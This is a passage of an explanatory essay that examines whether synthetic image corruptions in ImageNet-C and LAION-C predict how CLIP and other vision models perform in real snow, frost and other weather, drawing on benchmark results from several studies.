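Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of corruptions and related concepts, and easily found similar images for noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They show examples but don't count how many such images there are. For renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated the number in LAION and then retrained CLIP with almost none. No comparable count or experiment supports the claim about corruptions, and Wang and colleagues suspect the opposite, that CLIP's training data lacks computer-altered images.

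Their second piece of evidence is a plateau in scores. They rebuilt ImageNet-C with 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and tool, and found that modern models all score high and close together on it, while scores on their own new test vary widely. They acknowledge that a high score can mean either that the test is familiar or that the model generalises well, so the plateau doesn't show which explanation is right.

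It is also weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP. The 16 models in the main comparison all trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs at some stage, including the five that began as CLIP models. The task is also far easier because it has only 16 categories, and one of the fine-tuned CLIP models labels 99.8% of the clean photographs correctly. Zero-shot CLIP, choosing among 1,000 classes at severity 5, averages 24.5% with ViT-B/16 and 39.6% with ViT-L/14, so it is far from a plateau.

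The low scores on the new test are weak evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues chose how difficult to make them. They adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B did no better than guessing. One distortion hides 66% of the object at its mildest level and 92% at its strongest, which would be hard for a model no matter how often it had seen that distortion.

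The third piece of evidence is a distance between collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance. It compares the average embedding $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (how the embeddings spread and vary together) of two collections $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b - 2(\Sigma_a \Sigma_b)^{1/2}\right)$$

With embeddings from a CLIP ViT-B, the distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new test, which suggests that the new test is less like LAION. The distances don't show whether ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar, because the paper gives no distance for clean ImageNet photographs. If that distance were 38, for example, the corruptions would add almost nothing.

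I think the argument is plausible for mild blur and JPEG compression, which are common online, but much less plausible for severity 5 noise. CLIP's scores also suggest that it hasn't learned to ignore even the corruptions it has seen.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

The new test, LAION-C, applies six distortions at five levels to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of the 16 categories, which makes 131,040 images.

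| Distortion | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the photograph as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes |
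| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus two general-purpose chatbot models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people, mostly to check how hard the distortions are for humans. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each and had 2 seconds to choose a category. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one.

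These are some of the results, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Model or person | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 large | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% | 57.8% |
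| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 46.4% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 71.4% | 42.4% | 17.6% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Best person on each distortion | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

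Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions. The averages support this, but the models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, the best person averages 64% and EVA-02 averages 63%. The researchers also suspect that when stickers cover nearly the whole object, models identify it from what remains of the background, so they may not be solving the same problem as people.

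The scores for shapes and stickers are less certain than the rest because the paper reports them inconsistently. For a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-H/14, the main results give 64% on shapes and 25% on stickers, but the scores for the five levels average 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers.

Training on a distortion helps a great deal. Li and colleagues trained the same ViT-H/14 on more than 336,000 labelled images with the LAION-C distortions. Accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 70% to 97% on glitched images. This shows that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. The gains also make the general worry about exposure reasonable, although a model trained on web captions gets far fewer labelled examples of any one exact distortion.

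ImageNet-C scores still predict much of the ranking on LAION-C. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two tests is 0.66, which means they put about 83% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. ImageNet-C is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between two ImageNet-trained models, even for distortions it doesn't contain. LAION-C doesn't help with weather, though, because none of its six distortions resembles snow, frost or fog.

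### What the snow program leaves out

Real snow has depth, unlike the flat layer of flakes in ImageNet-C. Flakes near the lens are large and blurred, while distant ones merge into a haze, so a house across a valley fades more than a dog in the foreground. An overcast sky also softens shadows, and snow on the ground reflects light onto objects from below. Settled snow hides a car's roof, rounds off its outline, and turns the road and grass around it white.

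Simulated frost has a similar problem. It overlays a picture of ice on the whole image, which is a fair imitation of looking through a frozen window. But real frost on a leaf follows the leaf's edges and veins, changing its texture and leaving most of the scene unchanged.

Some indirect evidence suggests that these omissions matter. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) placed computer models of objects in front of photographed backgrounds and changed one thing at a time. With a linear probe on CLIP, accuracy on new objects fell by 42 points when the pose changed, 25 when the background changed, 20 when the size changed, and less than 3 when the colour of the light changed. They suggest that vision models are most robust to changes that simple pixel edits can imitate. The experiment did not include weather, but real snow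 can change the background by covering grass in white, which ImageNet-C's snow corruption never does.

The program could also make images harder to classify than real snow does. At severity 5 it turns much of the photograph pure white, which a camera's automatic exposure would often prevent. The web is also full of captioned photographs of real snow, so CLIP may have trained on more real snow than simulated snow. We can't tell from the code alone whether real weather is easier or harder for CLIP.

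### Do synthetic tests predict performance on real photographs?

Taori and colleagues asked a broader version of this question in 2020, before CLIP existed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Among the models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the newer set of ordinary photographs, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other.

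This is good evidence against treating robustness as one general quality, but weaker evidence about snow, because ImageNetV2 doesn't test weather. A classifier could become much better at recognizing objects through falling snow without improving on ImageNetV2.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked robustness to natural shifts between datasets more closely than robustness to other corruptions did, but training on either didn't make models much more robust to those shifts. ImageNet-R was a partial exception, because training with DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter photographs by computer, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on renditions.

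*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) comes closer to everyday image damage. The researchers tested 100 models on 8,900 photographs that blind people had taken to find out what was in front of them. Workers labelled the photographs with 200 ImageNet classes. Many of the images are blurred, badly framed, rotated, too dark or too bright.

Models that did better on ImageNet-C also tended to do better on the flawed photographs, but by less. A 10-point gain on ImageNet-C went with a gain of about 5.6 points on the photographs. The gain was 4.2 points for blur alone and 6.9 for brightness.

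The researchers estimated that accuracy was typically 32 points lower than on ImageNet for the blind photographers' unflawed pictures and 42 points lower for their flawed ones. Most of the loss came from how people photograph things when they can't see the result and aren't choosing pictures to put online, rather than from poor image quality. ImageNet-C can't measure that effect because it keeps the original photographs and changes only their appearance.

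The dataset has no category for snow or frost. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari used CLIP to measure how varied the photographs are, but their main results don't include CLIP's accuracy.

### Photographs of real weather

*OOD-CV* (2021) includes real weather. It sorts photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, boats and chairs, by whether their shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather is unusual. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the dataset to include 1,282 objects in unusual weather. Of these, 262 are aeroplanes and only 12 are sofas, whereas ImageNet-C adds snow to images of both indoor and outdoor objects.

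They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ordinary photographs of the ten objects, with and without data augmentation:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Weather photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9% | 71.5% | 12.4 points |
| Style transfer | 81.2% | 69.8% | 11.4 points |
| AugMix | 84.5% | 74.5% | 10.0 points |
| PixMix | 85.3% | 75.6% | 9.7 points |

PixMix blends training photographs with other patterns. Researchers had already shown that this kind of augmentation helps with synthetic corruptions. Here, AugMix and PixMix add 3 to 4 points on real weather, compared with about 1 point on ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues call the benefits of such methods marginal, which is fair, since PixMix removes less than a quarter of the drop. Still, these gains are more direct evidence about weather than the ImageNetV2 correlation, and they suggest that robustness to synthetic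 changes carries over a little to real weather.

The 12-point drop doesn't show that real snow is easier than ImageNet-C's snow, under which a supervised ResNet-50 loses 44 points. Choosing among ten objects is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, and Zhao and colleagues also cropped each photograph to its object.

There are too few photographs to tell whether accuracy differs between kinds of weather. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to sort the 500 weather photographs in the original dataset. They report 70% accuracy on 273 snow photographs, 66% on 74 rain photographs and 63% on 24 fog photographs. The margins of error are about 5, 11 and 19 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. There is no frost category. They also point out that the weather photographs differ from the training photographs in size and quality, which probably causes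 part of the drop.

CLIP sorted these photographs by weather, but the paper doesn't report how well CLIP recognises the objects in them. The main experiments in *OOD-CV-v2* don't include CLIP. None of the studies discussed here gives zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on real photographs of snow or frost.

### Snow from an image generator

The nearest substitute is snow that an image generator draws as part of the scene, so it can lie on objects and the ground. Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, to generate images of objects from 100 ImageNet classes and gradually add one of 14 changes. Six are weather or air conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms. The other eight are styles such as cartoon, sculpture and tattoo. The classifiers still chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

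| Classifier | ImageNet | Generated, unchanged | Generated, strongest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 67.7% | 87% | 81% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 76.8% | 87% | 69% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised with a newer recipe (DeiT-3) | 83.7% | 91% | 79% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 55.0% | 81% | 67% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 80.2% | 91% | 72% |

CLIP's ViT-B/16 loses 6 points, while the supervised versions lose 18 and 12. CLIP had no such advantage on ImageNet-C. Its smaller loss in the last column doesn't show that it handles realistic snow well, because that column averages all 14 changes, and more than half of them are the kind of rendition CLIP already excels at.

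The generated pictures also seem to favor CLIP even without added snow. CLIP with ViT-B/16 is 19 points more accurate on the unaltered generated pictures than on ImageNet, while the supervised ViT-B/16 gains only 10 points. One likely reason is that the filter for removing pictures that no longer show the right object relies partly on CLIP's similarity scores, so it tends to remove pictures that are hard for CLIP. Dünkel and colleagues added a second encoder, DINOv2, to reduce this bias. People who checked 300 of the remaining pictures found that only 1% didn't show the class, so wrong labels are unlikely, but this check doesn't measure how many hard pictures the filter removed.

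Recent studies of CLIP still tend to simulate the weather. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial rain and snow to pictures of 18 kinds of vehicle, and *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses artificial raindrops and streaks. A better test would be fairly simple to build for outdoor objects. A fixed camera could photograph the same cars, signs and buildings in clear weather and in snow. The objects and viewpoint would stay the same, as they do in ImageNet-C, but the pictures would have the depth, light and white ground of real snow.
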